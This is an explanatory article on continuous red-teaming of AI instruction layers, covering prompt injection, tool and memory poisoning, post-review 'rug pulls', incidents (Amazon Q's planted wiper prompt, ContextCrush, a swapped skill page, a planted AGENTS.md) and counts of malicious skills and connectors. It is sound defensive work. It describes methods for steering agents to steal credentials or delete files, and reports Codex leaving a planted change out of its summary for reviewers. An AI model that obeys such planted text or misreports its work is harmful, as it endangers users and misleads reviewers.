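# Continuous red-teaming of AI instruction layers: finding poisoned prompts, templates and connector descriptions

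## The text that instructs an AI system, and how it gets poisoned

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Most of the text that steers an AI application comes from the company that runs it, suppliers of add-ons, files it opens and notes it saved earlier, not from the chat window where people usually picture a tester typing hostile requests. The instruction layer is all the text that tells a model how to act, except what the current user types. An attacker who can change one sentence in that layer may change what the application does for everybody who uses it, without touching its code. Continuous red-teaming of the instruction layer means repeatedly checking that text for hidden instructions and unapproved changes.

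### One request, from the user's sentence to the model's input

An employee at a mid-sized firm might, for example, type a fourteen-word request to an AI office assistant: "Find the contract with our cleaning supplier and email the renewal date to Priya." The model may well receive several thousand words.

The rest comes from the orchestration layer, the software that assembles the model's input, chooses tools, keeps memory and passes work between agents (programs in which a model plans steps and carries them out with tools). It begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation, such as a rule against sending salary data outside the firm. Next comes a prompt template, reusable prompt text with slots that the application fills at run time, here with the date, the employee's name and the request. The firm may have written the template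 or taken it from a prompt library, a private or public store from which applications load prompts and templates. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists prompts beside data, models and code among the things that contributors upload to hosting platforms. A borrowed template is therefore a dependency, like a borrowed code package, and raises the same question about who made it.

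The assistant reaches the file store and the mail system through connectors, which link an AI application to an outside tool or data source. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under MCP, servers offer tools and their descriptions to AI applications. A tool description is the text the model reads to learn what a tool does and how to call it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, that the list of a tool's inputs can contain further descriptions, all free text that the model reads.

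The assistant may also load a skill, a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. This firm has one for reading contracts. The model then issues a search, and the application adds the contract to the input. The input also includes a note from memory that "Priya" means Priya in Facilities. If a second agent handles the mail, it works from a message sent by the first.

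If the firm runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anybody can download, the chat template also matters. This small program ships with the model and runs on every request, turning the conversation into the model's input format.

Products differ in detail, but the usual arrangement looks like this:

| Text | Who can write it | When it enters the input | Who sees it change |
|---|---|---|---|
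| System prompt | The operator's staff, and anyone else with access to the place where they store it | Every request | The operator's team, if it keeps a version history |
| Prompt template | The operator, or an outside contributor to a prompt library | When the matching feature runs | Whoever watches the library; an application may fetch the newest copy silently |
| Chat template | The model's publisher, or whoever repackaged the model | Every request | Hardly anyone, since it arrives inside the model download |
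| Tool description | Whoever runs the connector's server | After the application connects, then with each request | The application; a person only if the application shows the difference |
| Skill | The firm, an employee or an outside publisher | When the task seems to call for it | Whoever maintains the skill |
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can edit the file, send the email or publish the page | When a search or tool returns it | Perhaps the document's owner |
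| Memory | The agent, out of conversations and material it has processed | At the start of a session, or when a memory search finds it | The user, if the product displays memories and the user looks |
| Message from another agent | The other agent, and indirectly the authors of whatever it read | At the hand-off | Usually nobody, outside the logs |

An AI system is supposed to treat a retrieved contract as material to work with, not as instructions. The contract becomes part of the instruction layer only if the system follows a sentence in it as an instruction.

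Most of the difficulty is in the right-hand column, and connectors illustrate it well. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 specification for this part of the standard, allows a server's list of tools to change over time. Servers that support change notices "should" send one, which is a strong recommendation but not a requirement, and only applications that have subscribed receive it. The notice does not include what changed, so the application has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. The specification does not spell out whether rewording an existing tool's description counts as a change to the list. The list may also vary with the credentials on the request, so a security reviewer and a finance clerk could get different tools from the same server.

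According to Shen and colleagues, a tool's description field is free text that the Model Context Protocol does not validate and that never reaches most monitoring systems. The protocol's maintainers tell developers to distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, but admit that the protocol cannot enforce this.

Of all the text that instructs an AI system, memory has the least control over who writes it. According to MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ordinary conversation controls what a model remembers, so an attacker who gets an instruction into the conversation can get it saved for later sessions. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found companies trying this for advertising, through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through agent memory,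 traced an instruction that entered memory in the first session and that the software still supplied before the twentieth. In another of its traces, a memory search returned twelve facts, none of them the poisoned entry. The software then added seven linked episodes, one of which contained the poison, so a check of only the direct search results would have missed it.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

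All of this text reaches the model as one long sequence. Labels mark which part came from the operator, which from the user and which from a tool, but a model does not enforce them the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with an attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whether they come from an instruction or a quotation. David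 C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the flaw properly, and advises designers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found experimentally that models identify who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label.

The confusion also occurs without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) built 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text, asks for a revision and then adds a stray remark on the next line. All 20 models tested worked the remark into the revised text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Putting markers around the pasted text significantly reduced the error in 19 of the 20 models. The rate fell from 32.0% to 11.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from 19.0% to 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both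 rates fell to zero when the prompt also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers.

So markers are worth having, but the remarks in that trial contained no requests, and nobody was trying to defeat the markers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

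### Why a tool can do harm without anyone calling it

A connector's tool can still be harmful if nobody uses it, because the model receives its description anyway. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of events. The application first loads the tool descriptions into the system prompt, and the user's request follows. The model then decides whether it needs a tool, and which one, with every loaded description already in its input.

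Suppose the office assistant also has a currency converter, and somebody has hidden an instruction in the converter's description. Even though the employee's request has nothing to do with currencies, the instruction sits in the same input as the request and can influence how the model uses the mail tool. Shen and colleagues warn that during tool selection models treat text in these fields as system-level instruction, which gives it more weight than text in an ordinary document. The log of tool calls would show a search and an email, but no call to the converter.

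The model cannot catch the lie by inspecting the tool, either. It has no view of the code and relies entirely on the description.

### Kinds of poisoning

Context poisoning means placing harmful instructions or false information in text that a model will later read as context. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the term more narrowly, limiting it to an agent's memory and chat threads, and MITRE has a separate entry for tools. The broader definition is more useful to a tester because the same hidden sentence can affect a model from a template, a skill or a memory.

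In direct prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction into the model's input, typically by typing it as a user message. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material that the model processes, such as a web page, an email or a tool's response. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) makes the same distinction. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. The candidate does this without having access to the system.

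Tool poisoning is context poisoning through a tool's description or other metadata. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) classes it as a form of indirect prompt injection, which is fair, since the user did not type it. An instruction in a retrieved document, such as the doctored CV, does its harm when somebody asks about that candidate, whereas a poisoned tool description or system prompt accompanies request after request until someone removes it. It is also easier to examine in advance than incoming email, because a firm can list every description and template it has approved.

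Context poisoning does not need an instruction. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye et al.) distinguishes explicit tool poisoning, which contains harmful instructions, from implicit tool poisoning, which contains only misleading claims about how good a tool is, so that the model keeps choosing it over its rivals.

In training-data poisoning, a separate problem, the attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns. The effect is stored in the model's parameters, so it remains whatever text the application later supplies. *AI security testing*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, assigns this problem to a separate check, which compares the model's answers on a fixed test set with the behaviour its makers intended. Deleting a sentence from a tool description will usually fix a poisoned description, provided no copy has reached the agent's memory, but it will not fix a poisoned model.

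### Malicious change and innocent drift

Many changes to the instruction layer are harmless, such as a supplier correcting a tool description after a complaint or an operator adding holiday opening hours. Drift is any departure of text or behaviour from the approved state, malicious or not. A post-approval change is a change to a component after someone has reviewed it, and security people often call a malicious one a rug pull. Shen and colleagues list rug pulls among the threats that MCP leaves open, because the protocol requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity or content, and trust depends on a web address or a local file path. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* also covers attackers who alter the descriptions of harmless tools already in use.

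The wording of a tool description alone may not reveal the writer's motive. In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye and colleagues describe two real connectors, Context7 and exa-mcp-server, that both fetch current programming documentation. The description of Exa's tool strongly encourages models to use it for any task involving code and praises the quality of its results. A model may then choose it even when the user has asked for Context7 by name. The researchers count this as implicit tool poisoning. A marketing team could have written the same sentences without intending an attack, and the user would still have got the wrong tool. An operator therefore has reason to review every unapproved change, whatever the motive.

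An AI system's behaviour can change even when its instruction text stays the same. When a provider replaces the model, the new one may follow a sentence that the old one ignored, or apply a rule more loosely.

### What "continuous" adds, and the three families of test

An approval applies to a particular text read by a particular model. Both change afterwards, often on someone else's schedule, and the old test result then no longer describes the current system. OWASP therefore recommends that testers rerun their attacks regularly, at least before each deployment. "Continuous" testing means testing again whenever the text or the model changes, which need not be around the clock.

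Testing only through the chat box misses much of the instruction layer, because the tester controls only the user's message and tests only the text that the application loads for it. This does not trigger a skill for another kind of task, a memory in another account or an instruction that activates only on a particular phrase. OWASP advises testers to list every outside source of input, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages between agents, and to try prompt injection on each.

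The available tests fall into three families: reading the text, comparing it with an approved version, and running the system.

A person, a rule-based scanner or a second model can start checking prompts, descriptions and skills for anything that resembles a hidden instruction before a component goes into use. This method depends on suspicious wording, which is why Ye and colleagues consider such scanners weak against implicit tool poisoning, where the text contains no suspicious order.

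Comparing text with an approved version can detect a change without having to recognise an attack. The simplest method, pinning, stores a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that will almost certainly differ if even one character changes. The application then refuses or flags text that no longer matches. A corrected comma triggers this check just as a rug pull does, so somebody still has to judge the change. If the approved version was already poisoned, its fingerprint will still match, so pinning won't detect the poisoning.

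A behavioural test runs the system and judges its actions rather than its text. Testers send it requests and watch for actions it should not take, such as sending an email to an unknown address. Model output varies from run to run, so OWASP asks for repeated runs and for rates instead of a single pass or fail. It also asks that the tests use the configuration real users get. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of valid test runs in which the system carried out the planted instruction. Some poisoned components behave normally unless a trigger condition is met, such as a certain phrase appearing in a request. If none of the test requests meets that condition, the measured rate will be zero, however often the tester repeats them.

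## Incidents: how poisoned instructions reached real users

In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its coding assistant that contained a hacker's instructions. In October 2026 a security firm reported that somebody had planted an instruction file on a customer's computer. Both were attacks, but two other well-documented cases from 2026 were demonstrations by security researchers. One involved a service that supplies programming documentation. The other involved a skill in a public marketplace, which ran on the machines of people who thought they were installing a design tool.

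### Amazon Q, July 2025: an attack

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant whose extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code had more than 964,000 installs, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). A hacker added a prompt to the extension's source code, directing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The security firm Zenity used public GitHub records to trace the events in *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, and found two changes on 13 July. One put the prompt in a file, with code to start the assistant with every tool allowed and no request for confirmation. The other changed the packaging script to fetch this file when Amazon built a release.

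Only Amazon's maintainers should have been able to make those changes. The source code is public, so anybody can propose a change through a pull request, but a maintainer normally has to accept it. The hacker claimed in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* that submitting a pull request had been enough to get in. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, attributed the breach in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) to an access token in the project's automated build system that had overly broad permissions. AWS explained in a companion bulletin (2025) that a pull request could expose such a token if the build system ran it automatically. The hacker therefore probably used the pull request to get the token, which let them change the code without anyone's approval.

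Zenity could not find the pull request that the hacker said they had sent in late June. The hacker's account showed no activity that month, but Zenity checked only that account, so the hacker may have used another.

Amazon's release process then included the planted code automatically, and version 1.84.0 went out on 17 July. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from executing, and told Fortune (2025) the attempt affected no customer resources. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that people could see the faulty prompt running on customers' machines. It also quoted Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, who doubted that Amazon could know what had happened on those machines, because the prompt would have recorded its deletions only in a file on the same computer. Both accounts can be true, because a program can start but fail before it deletes anything. None of these reports identifies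 a customer who lost data.

AWS says its staff discovered the planted code while investigating the flaw that outside researchers had reported in its build service. Sources disagree on the dates. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), a copy of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, says researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and a clean version followed the next day. The GitHub timestamps in Zenity's timeline are better evidence, and they show that Amazon removed the code late on 18 July and released version 1.85.0 about four and a half hours later. Three people reviewed the removal, which was unusual for the project and suggests that Amazon already knew the code was malicious.

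By those timestamps, the poisoned version was the newest one for about 31 hours, and the altered packaging script stayed in place for five days. Customers did not learn of it until 23 July, when 404 Media published its story and AWS issued its bulletin. The hacker had reportedly wanted to see whether Amazon would admit what had happened, and the journalist McLaughlin concluded that AWS had failed that test. The delay mattered to anyone who still had 1.84.0, because the code remained in installed copies until users updated.

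Comparing the release with the code maintainers had reviewed would have exposed both changes, whatever they contained. Reading the text might also have worked, since it included an explicit order to wipe a computer. A behavioural test would have been less dependable. The packaging script fetched the file only for release builds, so a tester with a development build would have had a clean extension. Even in the release, a tester who checked for missing files would have found them all in place, because the prompt failed. Logging every program the extension started would have been a better check.

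Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes another small mistake in the configuration of the same build service, which the security firm's researchers found later. The mistake allowed a full takeover of AWS repositories. AWS fixed it and added an approval step that project owners can use to block untrusted builds.

### Context7, February 2026: a demonstration

Context7, one of the two rival documentation connectors in Ye and colleagues' example, let strangers write instructions for AI assistants as a normal feature, whereas the Amazon hacker first had to obtain a key. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 has around 50,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) and more than 8 million downloads.

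Maintainers of a code library could use a Context7 field named "Custom Rules" to advise assistants on how to use the library's documentation. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and fill in the field, and Context7 passed the rules on exactly as submitted. Researchers at the security vendor Noma Security showed that these rules could contain harmful instructions, and named the flaw ContextCrush.

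When a developer asked an assistant about the library, the assistant called Context7, which returned the rules together with the documentation. In Noma's test, the assistant then searched the developer's machine for files that hold passwords and keys, sent their contents to an outside repository and deleted local files. A developer who had checked Context7's reputation would have learned little about the person who wrote the rules. Noma's researchers added that attackers can manipulate the popularity rankings and trust scores of individual libraries.

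Noma found the flaw by studying the service, and Infosecurity Magazine reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Noma disclosed it on 18 February. Upstash, the company that runs Context7, started work the next day and released a fix on 23 February that cleans the rules before passing them on. The field had been open to abuse for longer than those five days, since the flaw existed before Noma disclosed it.

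The US government's National Vulnerability Database did not publish its entry, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), until 18 August, almost six months after the fix. Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical, but VulnCheck, the company that supplied the entry, rated it medium, at 6.4 out of 10.

The harmful text came in the tool's answers, so reviewing or pinning the connector's tool description would not have caught this attack. Upstash could have scanned each rule when a maintainer submitted it. A firm using Context7 could scan the answers before the model receives them. It could also register a test library whose rules contain a harmless instruction, request that library's documentation through its own assistant, and check whether the assistant follows the instruction.

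### A marketplace skill, June 2026: a demonstration on real users

The security firm AIR built a skill for making a landing page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill's own text contained no harmful command, but its setup steps sent the agent to an outside documentation page for further directions. AIR later altered that page.

AIR could change the page at any time because it owned the web address, which resembled an official Stitch address. To reach users, AIR submitted the skill to a collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

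At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once the skill was widely used, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. AIR designed the script to be harmless, so it only sent the user's email address to AIR.

No reviewer or scanner caught the skill, and the public learned of it from AIR's own account, published on 22 June. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the skill directory skills.sh, had rated the skill safe. They examined only the files in the package, which did not include the page. Three months later, Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's account against the traces on GitHub, including the pull request and its review. The skill file was still there on 23 September.

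AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR got that figure by counting the addresses it received, and it used the same write-up to promote a skill marketplace it was launching. The evidence for the method is stronger. Another security firm, Trail of Bits, had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and The Hacker News says attackers in real campaigns had for months submitted clean skills and put the harmful part on an outside site.

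Hoppe explains that a reviewer approves the instructions as they stand at the time, but the agent follows whatever it finds when it later handles a request. If part of the text is stored elsewhere, its owner can change it after the review without altering anything the reviewer saw. The same gap existed at Context7, where a firm could approve the connector one month and receive a stranger's newly written rules through it the next.

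AIR could give the agent new instructions without changing the skill file. Noma Security has argued that skills are fairly resistant to rug pulls because they are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand, whereas some MCP servers fetch their newest version every time an agent loads them, according to *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Help Net Security's summary of a Noma whitepaper. Noma is right about the file, but its argument doesn't cover AIR's method.

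A fingerprint of AIR's skill file would therefore have matched before and after the swap. To notice the swap, a tester would have had to compare a saved copy of every linked page with the live one, or rerun the skill after approval and watch for new downloads. A careful reader could also have stopped the skill at the first review. Hoppe found that the setup steps were what a competent author would write for a young product, and that only the address was wrong, because Google hosts Stitch on one of its own domains.

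### An instruction file in a Downloads folder, October 2026: an attack

Coding agents look for a file of instructions in the folder where they start working. OpenAI's agent, Codex, reads a plain text file named AGENTS.md, where developers explain things like how to run a project's tests. The security firm Forever Security found one in a customer's Downloads folder that nobody at the customer had knowingly put there. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes the 13-kilobyte file, which looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but included an instruction to install a malicious code package.

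In principle, almost anyone with a website could have put the file in the Downloads folder, because common browsers let a page save a file there without a click or a permission prompt. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, however, Forever Security could not determine how this particular file had arrived and only assumed that a browser had downloaded it. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of such a download with a harmless file, which confirms that the method works but not that the attacker used it here.

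The file reached the model because the customer's agent was using Downloads as its working folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Operating systems ask for approval before running a program from the internet, but not before an agent reads a text file.

Forever's monitoring software stopped the agent mid-session as it tried to install the package. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), which dates Forever's report to 22 October, the firm traced the instruction to the Downloads folder, not to the project's source code or dependencies. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years, but the age of the instruction file is unknown.

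Forever then reproduced the attack in its laboratory. Codex ran the planted code in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, inside an isolated virtual machine. Codex also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would also have started the attacker's code.

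The Claude Code part was a demonstration, because the researchers wrote the instruction file themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed the malicious instructions about half the time, less often than the other product. When it did, it redirected its traffic, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled, and they could use the token to take over the account. Help Net Security reports these rates without the number of attempts, and the two files contained different instructions, so the gap between the two products is hard to judge.

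OpenAI could not have found the file by testing Codex before release, because the file was on one customer's computer. The customer could have found it by searching for agent instruction files that nobody in the firm had written. Forever now recommends this search for Downloads folders and newly copied code. Comparing the agent's settings with an approved copy would reveal the later damage, but only after the agent had obeyed the file. Monitoring the agent's behaviour worked in this case, but it might have missed an unknown package. Forever's researchers describe blocking a known bad package as routine.

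NVIDIA demonstrated that a compromised code library could also write such a file, in this case an AGENTS.md, when it detected that Codex was running. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary for human reviewers. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of using a compromised library. That is a reasonable point about the damage, since a compromised library can already do plenty, but it is less reassuring for a team that relies on the agent's summaries to review code. Such a team could compare the instruction file before and after each build.

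### What case reports can establish

A single confirmed case proves that a route works. AWS's bulletin confirms that a hacker's prompt got into an official release, and Upstash changed its product after Noma's report. But these cases don't show how often such incidents happen, because incident reports leave out the releases, libraries, skills and folders that weren't poisoned.

Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and Clubic adds that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. These figures indicate how many people an attacker could reach by this route, but Forever reported only one planted file. Exposure may also be lower at other companies, because those that pay for software to monitor their agents probably use agents more than most.

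Most of the reports come from firms with something to sell. Forever makes software that monitors agents, and its researchers concluded that monitoring only the user is no longer enough. AIR criticized public marketplaces while launching its own. Their findings may still be true, and outsiders have confirmed parts of them, as Hoppe did for the skill. But the firms' commercial interests affect which cases people hear about and how they describe them. Help Net Security's summary of the Noma whitepaper, for instance, lists ContextCrush among dangerous combinations "seen in the wild" and ties each to "a real incident", although Infosecurity Magazine had reported no sign that anyone outside the research team had used the flaw.

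Quiet attacks are also less likely to become public. The Amazon hacker complained on GitHub, wrote a crude prompt and talked to a journalist. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, asked in The Stack whether Amazon had silently fixed other intrusions or whether some had gone unnoticed. An attacker who wanted to steal data would have had good reason to write a less conspicuous prompt and tell no one. Published cases could therefore understate the number of successful attacks, even as vendors' publicity makes the danger look more common than it is, and neither error can be measured from the cases alone.

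## Counts of poisoned components in public marketplaces

Measuring how common poisoned components are requires examining a whole marketplace or a fair sample of one. Several research groups and security vendors did this in 2026, mostly for skills. Their headline figures range from about one skill in 600 to more than one in eight. Much of the gap arises because the low figure counts confirmed skills, which people examined and judged malicious, while the high figure counts flagged skills, in which a scanner found something that looked like an attack or a serious weakness.

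### 157 malicious skills among 98,380

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) went through both stages in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they downloaded 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community sites that index skills stored on GitHub without vetting them. They called a skill malicious if it did at least one of six things, such as stealing credentials or inserting instructions to bypass an agent's safety controls, and its construction suggested intent rather than a bug.

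The researchers first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, using fixed rules for the code and a language model to help with the written instructions. This flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%. They ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside server. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 independently and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal functions look suspicious, such as password managers and software for authorised penetration testing.

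The count of 157 confirmed malicious skills is a minimum. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they limited each container to 60 seconds, so a test could end before a skill's trigger fired. To check for missed attacks, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that they had not confirmed. About 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work, and 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired. Scaled to all 4,130 skills, the missed attacks would add about 80, for a total of roughly 235. If every dormant trigger also concealed an attack, the total would pass 4,000, or about 4% of the collection. A trigger that has not fired is poor evidence either way, so the study supports a minimum of 0.16% much better than it supports any upper limit.

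The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation. This seems to overstate their value as evidence, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have called malware.

One actor made 54.1% of the confirmed skills (about 85), using a template to imitate well-known brands. If that actor had started a month later, the rate would have been less than half as high. The rate from one crawl is therefore a poor predictor of the next month's rate.

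Of the 632 separate problems the study found in the 157 skills, 532 were in the file of written instructions rather than in program code. Many of those instructions told the agent to download and run a program. Only 24 of the skills tried to override what the user or the system had told the agent to do, so a tester who looks only for such overrides would miss most of the harmful skills.

### One marketplace, several totals

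ClawHub is the main marketplace for skills for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. Three security vendors counted ClawHub's malicious skills within about a week of each other and got very different totals.

Koi Security audited 2,857 skills in late January and judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the vendor Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 skills from a historical copy of ClawHub that ran to 3 February and confirmed only 76 as malicious. By 5 February the vendor Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to a single account, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

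The total of 76 is low partly because Snyk's staff ran out of time to review all 534 skills (13.4%) that their scanner flagged as having at least one critical problem. The other 458 include skills that nobody had judged either way. In its blog post on the study, Snyk nevertheless presents the 13.4% as a "stark" finding about the marketplace. It also reports that 36.82% of skills have at least one flaw of some kind, but that figure includes careless mistakes that aren't attacks, such as developers leaving their own access keys in a file.

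Antiy's total is more than twice the number that Snyk's scanner flagged, so unfinished review cannot explain the whole difference. Counting rules may explain some of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted a copy under a new name or author as a separate skill. Counting every uploaded version would raise the total, and merging copies would lower it. The Snyk team found that one party had produced more than 40 malicious skills on the same pattern, which could reasonably be counted separately or as one attack.

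Removals affect the count just as much. Only 8 of the 76 confirmed skills were still available when Snyk published its report, so a crawl of the live site that day could have found at most those 8. The historical copy contained all 76.

Whether two of the surviving 8 skills count as malicious depends on the definition. The Snyk team writes that the two take "no malicious action per se", but they put hidden characters into everything the agent sends and try to persuade the model to drop its safety rules. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, describes the same two as rewriting the agent's identity and goals. A count limited to theft and damage would leave them out, although they are purer cases of a poisoned instruction layer than most of the skills it would include.

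*MalSkillBench* contains 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 607 present a harmless-looking task but first require the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. The paper concludes that the collection reflects a few large campaigns and consists mostly of conventional malware delivered through an agent. Counts of malicious skills therefore mainly measure ordinary malware delivered through a skill's instructions.

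Later writers have converted some of these totals into inconsistent percentages. *SkillGate* (2026) gives the 1,184 as roughly 20% of listed skills, but it would be about 30% of the 3,984 that Snyk analysed. *ASTELD* reports a further scan that found 824 among more than 10,700 skills, or under 8%. It credits the scan to Bitdefender, whereas *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes the 824 as Koi's own update. The number of skills on ClawHub was growing so fast that a percentage means little without the dates of both counts.

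Some totals are reported without the number of components examined. For example, the vendor Acronis identified more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills posing as utilities, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). That count is a warning about a campaign, but it can't be used to calculate the share of skills that are malicious.

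### What a flag is worth

The number of flagged components can be used to estimate prevalence only if someone checks how many of the flags are correct. Four studies allow at least a rough estimate. One, by the vendor Radware and the Technion in Israel, covers GitHub rather than a marketplace. Its researchers searched bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents, according to HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*. Another, *MalSkills* (2026), tested a new detector on seven skill registries.

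| Study | Flagged | Confirmed as malicious | Confirmed share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4,287 skills | 157 | 3.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 534 skills | 76, with the review unfinished | at least 14% |
| *MalSkills* | 620 skills | 400 | 65% |
| Radware and Technion, via HeadTopics | 2,281 hidden texts | 43 | 1.9% |

At these rates, a thousand flags could include 19 attacks or 645. The difference depends partly on the scanner's threshold. A scanner that flags every skill able to read a password file will catch more attacks, but it will also flag many more legitimate password managers. Hidden instructions are a good reason to inspect a text, but in the GitHub study, 67% of the hidden texts were harmless notes that development teams had left for their own agents in invisible comments.

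Two earlier scans that Liu and colleagues mention have the same problem, since neither checked whether the suspicious parts were there on purpose. One flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and the other, by Cisco, rated 10.7% as critical. Later scans have flagged many more skills. According to the website Live in the Future, the vendor ESET scanned nearly 900,000 skills between March and its May conference, classed about 25,000 (2.8%) as suspicious and blocked more than 3,000 (0.3%) as malicious. The 0.3% rate is close to the one from January, but the blocks are decisions by ESET's product, and the account gives no figure for how many of them a person checked.

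A researcher can correct a scanner's count of poisoned components by checking a sample of the flagged ones by hand and multiplying the count by the share confirmed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) does this for connectors in the official MCP registry. The correction accounts for false alarms but not for attacks the scanner missed. Estimating those would require examining a sample of the components that passed.

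### Counts of poisoned connectors

The counts differ even more for connectors. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) extracted about 31,000 tools from four registries and found suspicious tool descriptions or other metadata in only 18 servers. Five of those servers came from developers who had apparently not realised that naming other tools in a description can make a model call the wrong one. The study also counted 833 vulnerable servers, but these have weaknesses that somebody else could exploit, which is different from containing hostile text.

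*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 live servers in July 2026 and reported tool poisoning in 47 (11%). Island, which sells enterprise browsers, found a sign of instruction or output manipulation in about 3.3% of server builds. Island's category is broader than tool poisoning because it includes control characters that change what a person sees on the screen. Both figures count scanner findings, which do not establish that anyone meant harm.

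The choice of servers also affects the percentages. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and tried to connect to each. Only 48.8% answered properly, and 37.5% never started. A percentage of all listings therefore has many servers in its denominator that cannot harm anybody, unlike a percentage of live servers. Dead listings could explain a roughly twofold difference between the registry studies and the live audit. The remaining gap is far larger and probably comes from differences in what each study's software treats as suspicious.

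Duplicates also distort connector counts. *Exposed by Design* recorded 972 sightings of active servers, or about 640 after the researchers removed repeats. An OX Security researcher, writing in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), reduced 15,465 listings from five registries to 5,095 distinct hostnames. Merging by hostname can undercount servers, since one host may run several unrelated ones, but a count of listings can include the same poisoned server five times, once for each registry.

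### OX Security's 22%, 26% and 82%

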